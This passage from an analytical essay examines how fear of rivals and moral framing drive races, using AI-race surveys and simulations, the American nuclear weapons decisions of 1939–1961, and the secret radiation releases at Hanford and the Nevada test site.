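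The experiment tests position and reciprocity but not moral framing. The players knew nothing about their rival's character. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Moral claims could still matter through reciprocity. If people cut corners when they see a rival doing it, they may also do so if persuaded that the rival is the kind of actor who would. A follow-up experiment could test this by varying the description of the opponent.

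Running that follow-up on AI models would be inexpensive but not very informative about people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and found that a model could recite the rules correctly while losing track of the state of the game. Rewording the task without changing the rules could also change a model's choices.

### Opinion when China is in the question

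An earlier experiment did randomise messages about an AI race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results the next year, as described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. One group saw nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist message, in which a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
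- a risk message, in which Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war
- a common-humanity message with the same warning, in which Stephen Hawking spoke of using AI for the good of all

Respondents then rated their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some American advantages. Only the risk message made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist message had no noticeable effect on either answer, possibly because everyone had already read about the race. That message was also about staying ahead, not about China's values being worse. Many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, since the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

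Those answers date from before ChatGPT, when few people had reason to think about AI. Newer surveys present the trade-off more directly, but they measure opinion and don't randomise messages. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China down, so they want both but choose rules when they have to pick.

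A September 2026 poll found less agreement. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Agreement may have been lower because "slow down" sounds like a bigger sacrifice than "stricter rules".

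Wording matters even more in the poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Only the speed option mentioned a rival, and the pollsters did not ask those who favoured care what they would do if it meant losing. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held that view. About eight in ten called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

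Only one of these polls shows a change in opinion. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, the same people answered before and after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, an increase the pollster gives as 14%, presumably meaning percentage points. Half still wanted limits. Mentioning the threat seems to have persuaded a minority, although people asked the same question again after a warning may guess what answer the pollster expects.

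### Acting out the race

Role-play exercises come closer to the decisions leaders might face. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, and commit to their moves before learning what the others have done. A facilitator decides the results, partly with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' observations from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

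No team in those games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about AI risks, and those in company roles spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

Even when the leading side had done thorough safety work, the side that was behind also often started a conflict because it feared that its adversary would lock in its power and values. Over the years, the facilitators, who all described themselves as committed to Western values, became more willing to accept China winning, especially under an agreement that let Western states keep their autonomy. They came to see such guarantees for both democracies and non-democracies as critical, because they reduce what a loser has to fear. But in the few games where the teams agreed to slow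 down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as diligent about safety as the American one, and the companies as the least responsible. The players were mostly Western, so their portrayals are evidence of what they imagine and tell us almost nothing about the Chinese government itself.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the moves and then co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. There was no comparison group that played without a rival. The rules also gave teams a reason to hurry. Each team had conditions for victory, and teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting might have meant not finishing at all, whereas a real government would still exist after a six-month delay.

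### From individuals to governments and companies

People who run governments and companies differ from online volunteers playing for a few pounds, but perhaps less than one would expect. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), and concluded that scholars tend to overstate the differences in how the two make decisions. Opinions about AI differ more. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, and found that the voters were much more likely to want slower development. A public majority for caution is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory will choose.

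Wildschut and colleagues pooled 130 comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) and found that groups competed more than individuals did in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. This was partly because people distrust groups more than they distrust individuals. This suggests that the laboratory race, with one person on each side, may understate how readily two organisations would provoke each other.

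On the other hand, organisations have lawyers, regulators, boards and written procedures, any of which can stop a decision that a single player would make in seconds. They also have payrolls and investors, which give them reasons to hurry that laboratory games don't reproduce. Organisations also divide up responsibility. In Bandura's shock experiment, students who shared responsibility for the punishment as a group chose stronger shocks than students who were individually responsible. A company in which one team sets the deadline, another shortens the test and a third approves the release may take risks even if none of them has much moral conviction.

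## Nuclear weapons: deciding to build because the enemy would

Between 1939 and 1961, American leaders built the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, the hydrogen bomb for fear of a Soviet one, and large numbers of long-range missiles for fear of a Soviet lead. Both enemies were brutal dictatorships, so the claim that their values were worse was easy to believe, and largely true. American leaders knew much less about their enemies' progress, which historians can now check.

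### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe soon warned the British and American governments that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, grew out of those warnings. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, gave this fear in *The Franck Report* as the main reason for the scientists' haste. They had thought Germany had the skill to make the weapon and would do so "without any moral constraints" on its use. Their chairman, James Franck, had left Germany in 1933.

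Those who argued for building the bomb because Germany would were right that Hitler had few scruples, but wrong to expect a German bomb. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it left its physicists with a small reactor project. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They seem to have made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did hear. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found firmer evidence, in a German physicist's papers in newly captured Strasbourg, that Germany had no bomb and had not even got a reactor to work.

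The project no longer had the rival that had justified it, but it did not slow down. Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, later testified that they never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

In the usual account, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project in protest. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Once Rotblat learned that there would be no German bomb, he had no reason to stay, and he left before Christmas 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves*, cautions that the story is more complicated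 than an ethical resignation and notes that it apparently became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in 1985. A four-decade-old memory of a dinner is weak evidence by itself, but Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

Rotblat also recalled that some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the physics would work, some because they hoped to end the war with Japan sooner, and others because they worried about their careers. None of these reasons required a rival with a bomb. Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but by 1945 it had cost nearly $2 billion and no longer depended on that fear.

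Franck's group used America's good reputation as an argument for restraint. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, so that the United States could say it had such a weapon and had not used it. They argued that a country that secretly built the bomb and then dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others to trust its proposals for abolishing it. They pointed out that the United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and that the public approved of this even if gas would have shortened the war.

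The same scientists remarked in passing that Russia and China "value human life less" than Western peoples do. They still thought an agreement was possible, because Russia too would fear losing Moscow and Leningrad. Believing that the West had better values did not have to lead to a race, since these scientists expected fear to make the other side keep an agreement.

For readers who thought international control was hopeless, the Franck Report also made a case for waiting based only on American advantage. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. If a race was coming anyway, the report argued, the United States should delay its start until the American stockpile was large.

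Neither argument changed the decision. Gordon Arneson, who worked for the committee advising the secretary of war, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the Franck Report and other scientists' papers had raised the question of how to use the bomb. The committee still favoured direct military use against Japan at the first opportunity. Army censors later inked out sentences in every copy of the Franck Report.

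### The case against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later the Soviet Union exploded its own atomic bomb, and officials in Washington were shocked. But Herbert York pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had predicted at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years. The Soviets took four years and six weeks. Many officials had forgotten the prediction or had never heard it, and it did not fit their picture of a technically backward country.

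The shock mattered because they now had to judge how close the Soviets were to a hydrogen bomb, with almost no direct evidence. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) records that on 3 November the participants completely agreed on only one point about the bomb's advantages, which was that the United States would have to start by assuming the Soviets were working on it too. The assumption was sensible and turned out to be true, but it was no help in judging how far the Soviets had got.

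The majority of the General Advisory Committee thought this mattered less than the nature of the weapon. In an annex drafted by James Conant, the president of Harvard, and signed by five other members, they argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". A hydrogen bomb has no natural limit on its power, because its makers can keep adding cheap fuel. Using one would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, so they thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that building it would not deter the Russians from building theirs, and that the United States could put some limit on total war by setting an example and declining to build it.

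The committee objected to some uses of fusion but strongly favoured a "booster", in which a little fusion makes an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

Fermi and Rabi went further in their own annex. They thought the weapon was evil in any light because its destructive power had no limit. If they were right, a virtuous country has no better claim to it than any other.

### The case for it

Strauss took the opposite view, telling Truman that the danger came from human behaviour and not from the bomb's "physical nature". On that view, what matters is who owns the bomb, and if the United States abstained, the Soviet government could easily be the only owner. He supported his premise about atheists with a sentence from George Washington, who had doubted that national morality could survive without religion. He also pointed out an inconsistency in the position of some of the committee's members.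 In June 1945 they had told the secretary of war that fusion was among the most important subjects to study, and that it might yield bombs a thousand times more powerful.

Strauss's distrust was narrower than the phrase about atheists suggests. He thought that they would not copy a good example, but he did not think them incapable of a bargain. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman the Atomic Energy Commission's divided advice on 9 November, with three members against building the bomb and two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, in favour. Even Strauss and Dean wanted the United States to approach Moscow first, in secret, about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead only if that failed or seemed unlikely to work soon. By the time of his letter on 25 November, Strauss was recommending that work proceed at the highest priority.

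Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the advisers' moral reasoning. He saw no moral difference between one explosion that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that scorched the same area. He also said it was inconsistent to single out the hydrogen bomb for objection while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could retaliate just as well.

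According to McMahon, the advisers replied that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to need so big a bomb, and that the United States could destroy those with the bombs it had. They argued that the new weapon could therefore greatly increase civilian deaths while adding little to American strength. McMahon answered that air bases, oil fields and troops in the field would also make good targets, and that an attacker with a few hydrogen bombs could inflict greater punishment within hours than Germany had suffered in the whole war.

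Both camps thought they were defending American values. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, thought the country stood for peace, and feared that if it built the bomb, much of the world would conclude it had resigned itself to war. Dean worried that America's friends in Western Europe would lose confidence in it. McMahon thought New Yorkers were entitled to know that a merchant ship might carry a Soviet hydrogen bomb into their harbour, and he wanted Truman to take the matter to the United Nations. He wrote that offering to give up the bomb in return for enforceable controls would protect America's moral position, and that only a country that refused would have lost its own. He dismissed disarmament by example as the psychology of appeasement.

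The Commission and McMahon also disagreed about verification. The Commission believed it could detect a first Soviet test. McMahon had heard that the fusion fuels would leave no trace on distant instruments, and he asked what good it would do to learn of a test if the United States was already too far behind to catch up.

### Seven minutes

For a while Secretary of State Dean Acheson considered a compromise. According to State Department minutes, he proposed an 18-to-24-month moratorium on the hydrogen bomb, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". Each side might post four observers in the other's country. If that caused trouble, the two sides could do without inspection, on the theory that the Soviets could not finish a bomb in that time anyway. Since the Commission put the minimum development time at three years, the delay might have done little harm, at least if the Soviets were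 starting from about the same point.

Acheson gave up the idea. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in the New York Review of Books in 1982 that Acheson had asked Oppenheimer and Conant why they thought Moscow would follow an American example, and that neither gave him a solid reason, then or later.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States to lack it, and predicted that abstaining would not stop others from developing it. The chiefs mentioned morality only to say that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. By 19 January 1950, Truman had told his staff that the paper made good sense.

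On 31 January 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with his three advisers on the question, Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Johnson. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." The quotation reached Bundy through Acheson's assistant, who probably had it from Acheson. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that he had a duty to ensure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

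Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and the answer did not depend on their morals. Fear of an armed rival seems to have been the main reason for his decision, though domestic politics contributed. The Communists had just won in China, and McMahon was hinting at trouble in Congress if Truman said no. Yet the word "intolerable" implies a judgement about the weapon's owner. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, and no American president treated that as a reason to race. Americans could still worry about the Soviet Union without thinking it godless, and the Berlin blockade had recently given them grounds to.

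Moral distrust had more influence on which options reached Truman than on his choice among them. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly from the options his advisers gave him. But nobody presented him with the kind of mutual test ban that Fermi and Rabi had sketched, which needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy found no sign that anyone even asked the two physicists to elaborate. He blamed secrecy, narrow staff work and personal quarrels, but above all the contrast between a Soviet menace that officials knew and a weapon that no one yet knew how to make.

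In *Comments on Policy Planning Staff Draft Paper* (Hickerson, 1950), an assistant secretary of state complained that a draft on atomic control assumed that using the bomb was morally wrong and relied in considerable part on Soviet good faith. McMahon dismissed the Fermi–Rabi pledge as "a mere paper pledge". He questioned whether outside detection would catch a cheat, but neither man showed that it would fail. Fermi still held to the idea in 1954, when he testified that one should have tried to outlaw the bomb "before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

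### NSC 68 and the means a free society may use

Lilienthal won one concession in January, a general review of American military and foreign policy. He had hoped it would delay the bomb, but Truman ordered the review and approved the weapon on the same day. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret paper that Paul Nitze and his State Department staff finished in April 1950. *NSC 68* became a standard statement of the case for an unrelenting Cold War.

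NSC 68 described the Soviet Union as driven by "a new fanatic faith", opposed to America's own, that sought absolute authority over the rest of the world. It said that a free society cannot use whatever means it likes in response and must treat force as a last resort. But it also said that no measure, "covert or overt, violent or non-violent", would endanger the integrity of the American system if it served to frustrate the Kremlin's design. The only conditions were that the measure suit that purpose and not be so excessive or misdirected that it made enemies of the Soviet people instead of their rulers.

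This is a nearly pure example of the moral argument for an exemption, though it includes a limit. The drafters rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, but they also refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The distinction between rulers and people is hard to apply to a bomb that destroys whole cities.

NSC 68 cannot have caused the hydrogen bomb decision, because it came afterwards. Its rhetoric did not immediately persuade Truman to spend more, either. He held back until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which military spending roughly tripled.

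### Could the United States have waited?

In 1975 York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out what would probably have happened if Truman had followed his scientific advisers' advice. He assumed the worst case, that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and carried on.

In reality, the United States exploded its first superbomb in November 1952, with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1953 used some fusion fuel but was far smaller, probably weaker than a 500,000-ton fission bomb the United States had tested nine months earlier. The Soviets tested a true superbomb in November 1955. In York's alternative histories, the United States would still have had its big fission bomb, so the 1953 test would at most have brought the Soviets level. It would also have set off an American crash programme, which would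 have had better computers than in 1950 and data from booster tests.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible result of waiting | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of waiting | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested within a few months of each other. Turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years, and the United States had more factories and far more atomic bombs. York concluded that the common belief that the United States had a narrow escape was almost surely wrong. He thought restraint would have had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but that the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

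York's most probable case is weaker than his worst case. Both assume that American scientists, starting later, would have found the key design idea at least as quickly as they did. But only the most probable case depends on the Soviets learning from an American test. It assumes that they needed the test to show them that a better design existed, and that they may have learned something from its fallout. Soviet weapons scientists later said they had got nothing useful from the fallout.

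Bundy accepted York's technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political consequences. The public would have seen the Soviets make a breakthrough after the United States had decided to abstain, and a comparison of stockpiles would have reassured few voters.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a leading dissident, took a bleaker view of Moscow. In a memoir passage reproduced by EncycloSearch, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint, temporary or permanent, as "a clever feint" or as stupidity. Either way, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake. Sakharov had worked on the bomb since 1948 and knew the system well, but he was a young physicist at the time and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so his account is an informed judgement made without any record of what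 Stalin would have done.

York and Sakharov can both be right, though they are often set against each other. Sakharov's account contradicts the majority's hope that Moscow would follow an American example of restraint, but York's calculation already assumes that Moscow would not. If both are right, waiting would have been fairly safe for the United States, but the Soviets would not have held back in return. Whether Stalin would have agreed to a mutual test ban remains uncertain, because Sakharov was describing unilateral American steps and nobody offered Stalin a deal. York also noted that a few years' delay would have left the problem to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

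Sakharov's account also supports Strauss's forecast, but not his reason for it. By his telling, the Soviets would have suspected a trick and kept building, and American officials reasoned in much the same way about Soviet promises. Soviet scientists also had moral grounds of their own. According to AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, Sakharov remained convinced all his life that his weapons work had been necessary for his country and for the world.

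Both sides of the American debate predicted the timing of a Soviet hydrogen bomb poorly. Strauss feared in 1949 that one might be nearly complete, but it was six years away. The committee's majority doubted that the Soviets would build one within ten years. The Commission came closest, guessing that the Soviets would need about as long as the United States. Threat inflation therefore explains part of the urgency but not the whole decision, because a Soviet programme did exist. Both countries went on to test these weapons in the open air, which harmed people who lived downwind.

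### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1959. By August 1958, with Khrushchev boasting of mass production, the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

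These were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders chose to. The analysts had hardly any evidence of missiles in the field. American U-2 spy planes found no sign of a large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the overflights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

Public discussion soon treated the number of missiles the Soviets could have as the number they would have. The columnist Joseph Alsop told readers to expect about 1,000 Soviet missiles against 70 American ones by 1961. John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in the Senate in 1958 and made it a theme of his presidential campaign in 1960. The claim helped Democrats, who needed an issue against President Eisenhower, a popular former general. It also helped the Air Force, which had the highest estimates and stood to gain the most money. Eisenhower doubted that the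 gap existed but would not reveal the secret photographs that gave him reason to.

Satellite photographs settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviets had. The first successful spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, but in June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after analysts had studied more film, it had fallen to between 10 and 25. The Soviets actually had about four, a tenth of the American force.

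American leaders made the moral claim forcefully throughout, but it varied much less than estimates of Soviet missile numbers did. Campaigning in Salt Lake City in September 1960, Kennedy described the Cold War as a contest between freedom under God and "ruthless, godless tyranny". Eisenhower had said much the same in his 1953 inaugural address, where he contrasted freedom with slavery and light with dark. The two men shared a view of Soviet communism, yet Eisenhower resisted demands for a crash build-up and Kennedy campaigned for one. Their beliefs about the number of Soviet missiles and their positions in an election explain this difference better than their values do.

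Moral framing probably helped the inflated numbers spread. People who already believe that an enemy will do whatever harm it can tend to take an estimate of what it could build as a prediction of what it will build. This is an inference, because nobody measured at the time how people interpreted the figures.

The United States went ahead with a large missile force even after it corrected its estimate of Soviet strength. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, and the White House hastily denied it. The administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. But he knew by the autumn of 1961, before the first Minuteman was in service, how few missiles the Soviets had. By then the Air Force was asking for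 far more than 1,000, and Congress also wanted a large force. Khrushchev's bluff had been exposed, and the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to close the gap.

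## Nuclear production and testing: who bore the relaxed safeguards

People who lived near America's plutonium plants and test sites were exposed to risks without being asked. Officials who saw the weapons programme as the defence of the free world could treat any delay as a danger to the whole country and weigh it against a small risk to a few thousand neighbours. Secrecy protected that judgement from challenge, because neighbours who did not know about a radioactive release could not object to it or ask how it fitted with the freedoms the programme was meant to defend.

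### The Green Run

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel and then dissolving it in acid, which released radioactive gases. The most dangerous was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. By 1949 Hanford had three main safeguards against it. Workers usually let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days, so that almost all the iodine decayed, and scrubbers removed about 90% of the rest. Staff also timed releases for weather that would keep the gases from settling nearby. Daily iodine emissions had by then fallen a thousandfold from their wartime highs, according to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

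On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford began dissolving fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the chimney, twice what the planners had predicted and far more than the roughly 15 curies released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

The Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. In March 1949 its aircraft lost track of Hanford's emissions within two miles because the plant's safeguards worked so well. On 25 October, a month after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to make a larger release, with weaker safeguards, over American citizens. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, they shortened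 the cooling time to imitate Soviet plants, which they presumed to be less efficient or less careful.

Fear of an armed rival is enough to explain the decision to run the test. The surviving planning memorandum gives a military reason for it, "the intelligence requirements of the country", and the guess about Soviet plants could have been based on assumptions about Soviet haste as easily as on assumptions about Soviet morals.

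The weather was poor for the test, and two of the officials in charge later disagreed about whether the contractor or the Air Force had decided to go ahead. The gases stayed over the area for days. Radioactivity reached 400 times the level then permitted for continuous contamination on plants, and about 80 times the limit in animals' thyroids. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel negligible, but he wrote that his radiation safety staff would resist any repetition. Experts inside the plant still objected despite the secrecy, but they did not yet know that people would take in most of the iodine through milk.

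The Green Run probably killed nobody. The Advisory Committee estimated 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, and Hanford's routine emissions between 1944 and 1947 had been about 80 times larger. In 2002, a federally funded study of people who had grown up near the plant reported no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The military benefit also seems to have been small. A 1952 Commission report on detection methods mentions the Green Run only in a list of times a certain instrument was used.

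Nobody warned the residents, who learned of the release in 1986. Security agents had already deceived local farmers in 1946, when they introduced Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, as an Agriculture Department expert testing a device that measured the vigour of livestock. He was secretly measuring iodine in the animals' thyroids. Herde later recalled that news of a regional iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact".

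### Secrets kept from the neighbours

Some of this secrecy had a military purpose, since the Soviet Union could have hidden its plants better if it had known how Americans were looking for them. But officials often justified the secrecy by citing how the American public might react. Between 1949 and 1952, the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Utah desert in 65 tests of weapons meant to contaminate ground. A memorandum prepared for Truman called the risk negligible and warned that the public might react badly out of ignorance. Joseph Hamilton, who strongly advocated the weapons and also chaired the panel on the tests' safety, wanted to keep uranium prospectors with Geiger counters away from the site. He then proposed announcing the tests, but officials refused.

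At Los Alamos, scientists released radioactive lanthanum in 244 tests of bomb components between 1944 and 1961. After more than 120 tests, the laboratory began limiting them to times when the wind blew away from the town and the laboratory. Those winds usually carried the clouds north and east, where several Pueblo Indian and Spanish-speaking communities lay within twelve miles. These communities still received lower doses than Los Alamos, and the Advisory Committee put the expected number of cancer cases from the whole programme at 0.4. But many of the people the wind rule protected knew about the tests, while the laboratory made no concerted effort to tell the Pueblo people until 1994.

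### Public tests in Nevada

The United States held its first atomic test in New Mexico in 1945 and the next few on Pacific islands. Testing there was safer for Americans but slow and expensive. IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books*, a collection from a Maryland research institute, quotes a 1948 memorandum by Rear Admiral Parsons, who believed distant testing taught the public to fear fallout. He thought it was time to "lay the ghost of an all-pervading lethal radioactive cloud". Other planners favoured the North Carolina coast, where the prevailing winds and the Gulf Stream would carry fallout to sea.

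The Korean War made speed more important. In July 1950 Gordon Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, asked the military to let nothing delay the next tests. That December, a Commission report called closeness to Los Alamos so desirable that it "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects". North Carolina was far from Los Alamos, and the government did not control enough land there. Truman approved a bombing range near Las Vegas for the tests based on the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1950), which rated it safer than the other two western candidates. The memorandum promised safety only for relatively small explosions and acknowledged that the questions about large ones were "not satisfactorily answered at present". It justified the site by urgency, cost and convenience, and did not mention the free world.

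In January 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission's handbill *Warning* told people near the test site that health authorities expected no danger and that nobody would announce the time of any test.

The commissioners soon began to relax the limit on the size of tests. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, *Meeting No. 863* (1953), they approved an extra test with an unusually high yield on 18 May 1953. Dean worried about severe fallout. Alvin Graves, representing the test organisation, replied that his team could choose the weather very carefully and explode the bomb high in the air. When Dean asked whether to tell the public the size, Graves and a general thought it unnecessary.

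The next day a different test dropped fallout on St. George, a small town in Utah. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 865* (1953) records readings of up to 6 roentgens, a unit of radiation exposure, and officials' advice that townspeople stay indoors from 9 a.m. until noon. Officials thought this had very probably kept everyone below the permitted maximum. Graves told the commissioners that the rules for deciding when to fire were not written down but that his staff followed them rigidly. Commissioners Henry Smyth and Eugene Zuckert attributed the lack of serious fallout on populated areas partly to good luck. Asked whether a tight schedule made the testers take chances, Graves said no, but he acknowledged that people could make mistakes at the end of a very tiring series.

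Zuckert now wanted to reconsider the extra test. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 866* (1953), he warned that one unforeseeable incident could end testing in the United States, and noted that the Commission had asked for the president's approval without telling him how big the bomb was. Smyth saw no great danger from the yield but worried about public relations. The test went ahead in June.

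Utah ranchers lost many sheep that spring. The Commission denied that fallout was responsible, but in 1980 a House subcommittee concluded that fallout was more likely than not the cause, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported. The subcommittee also found that the Commission had knowingly disregarded and suppressed evidence of the link.

The moral argument appears plainly in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955), a booklet for people living near the site. It called them "active participants" in a programme that had helped to defend "the free world", thanked them for accepting risk "without fuss", and advised them not to worry about fallout. It also described real improvements: the testers would use taller towers to reduce fallout, cap the yields, apply stricter weather limits and announce each test's date. The Commission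 approved written safety criteria that February, though its *Meeting No. 1060* (1955) records a decision not to issue a press release about them.

The stricter criteria caused delays. Senator Clinton Anderson wrote that the weather might satisfy them on only one day in 25, and asked whether Nevada was still useful for anything but very small bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955), a transcript, records the commissioners' reactions. Thomas Murray said that they "must not let anything interfere" with the series. Willard Libby thought the public would have to get used to fallout as one of the "facts of life". Strauss, now chairman, answered that this was all right "if you don't live next door to it". He said that the testers "apparently always plaster" St. George, and that if the choice were his alone he would ship the two largest bombs to the Pacific.

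Strauss had urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because he believed atheists would not hold back. He distrusted the Soviet Union, but he also worried about Utah and was the commissioner most uneasy about the site. He still went along with the majority, and that April he told the public that fallout had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to a newspaper report headed *Dangers from Tests*. In the transcript, the commissioners discuss weather, delay and angry neighbours. The appeal to the free world appears instead in the booklet, where it helped win consent for a programme that was already moving ahead without it.

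### Cancers, lawsuits and compensation

Iodine-131 from nuclear tests in Nevada reached almost every American county, and most of the dose came from fresh milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that it could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers (Los Angeles Times, 2003), with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because nobody measured most people's doses at the time and the risk from a given dose is uncertain. The institute now describes the risk to any one person as small. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, congressional investigators later found that the institute had substantially delayed its report, although its data showed that many children had received higher doses than scientists had believed.

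Judge Logan recounts in *Allen v. United States* that nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries. A lower court found the government negligent, but the appeals court reversed that judgement in 1987 because federal law protects officials' policy choices from such suits (summarised in LSU's *Atomic Fallout Cases*). The government's defence was therefore stronger because officials had acted deliberately.

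Congress created a radiation compensation scheme in 1990. By 2024 it had paid $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people, according to Cronkite News' *Navajo Nation rallies at U.S. Capitol for radiation compensation* (2024). It closed to new claims that June, and Congress revived it in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page lists payments of $100,000 for people who lived downwind of the tests and later developed certain cancers. Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused their cancer. The law now covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico and parts of Nevada and Arizona, but it does not cover people who lived downwind of Hanford.

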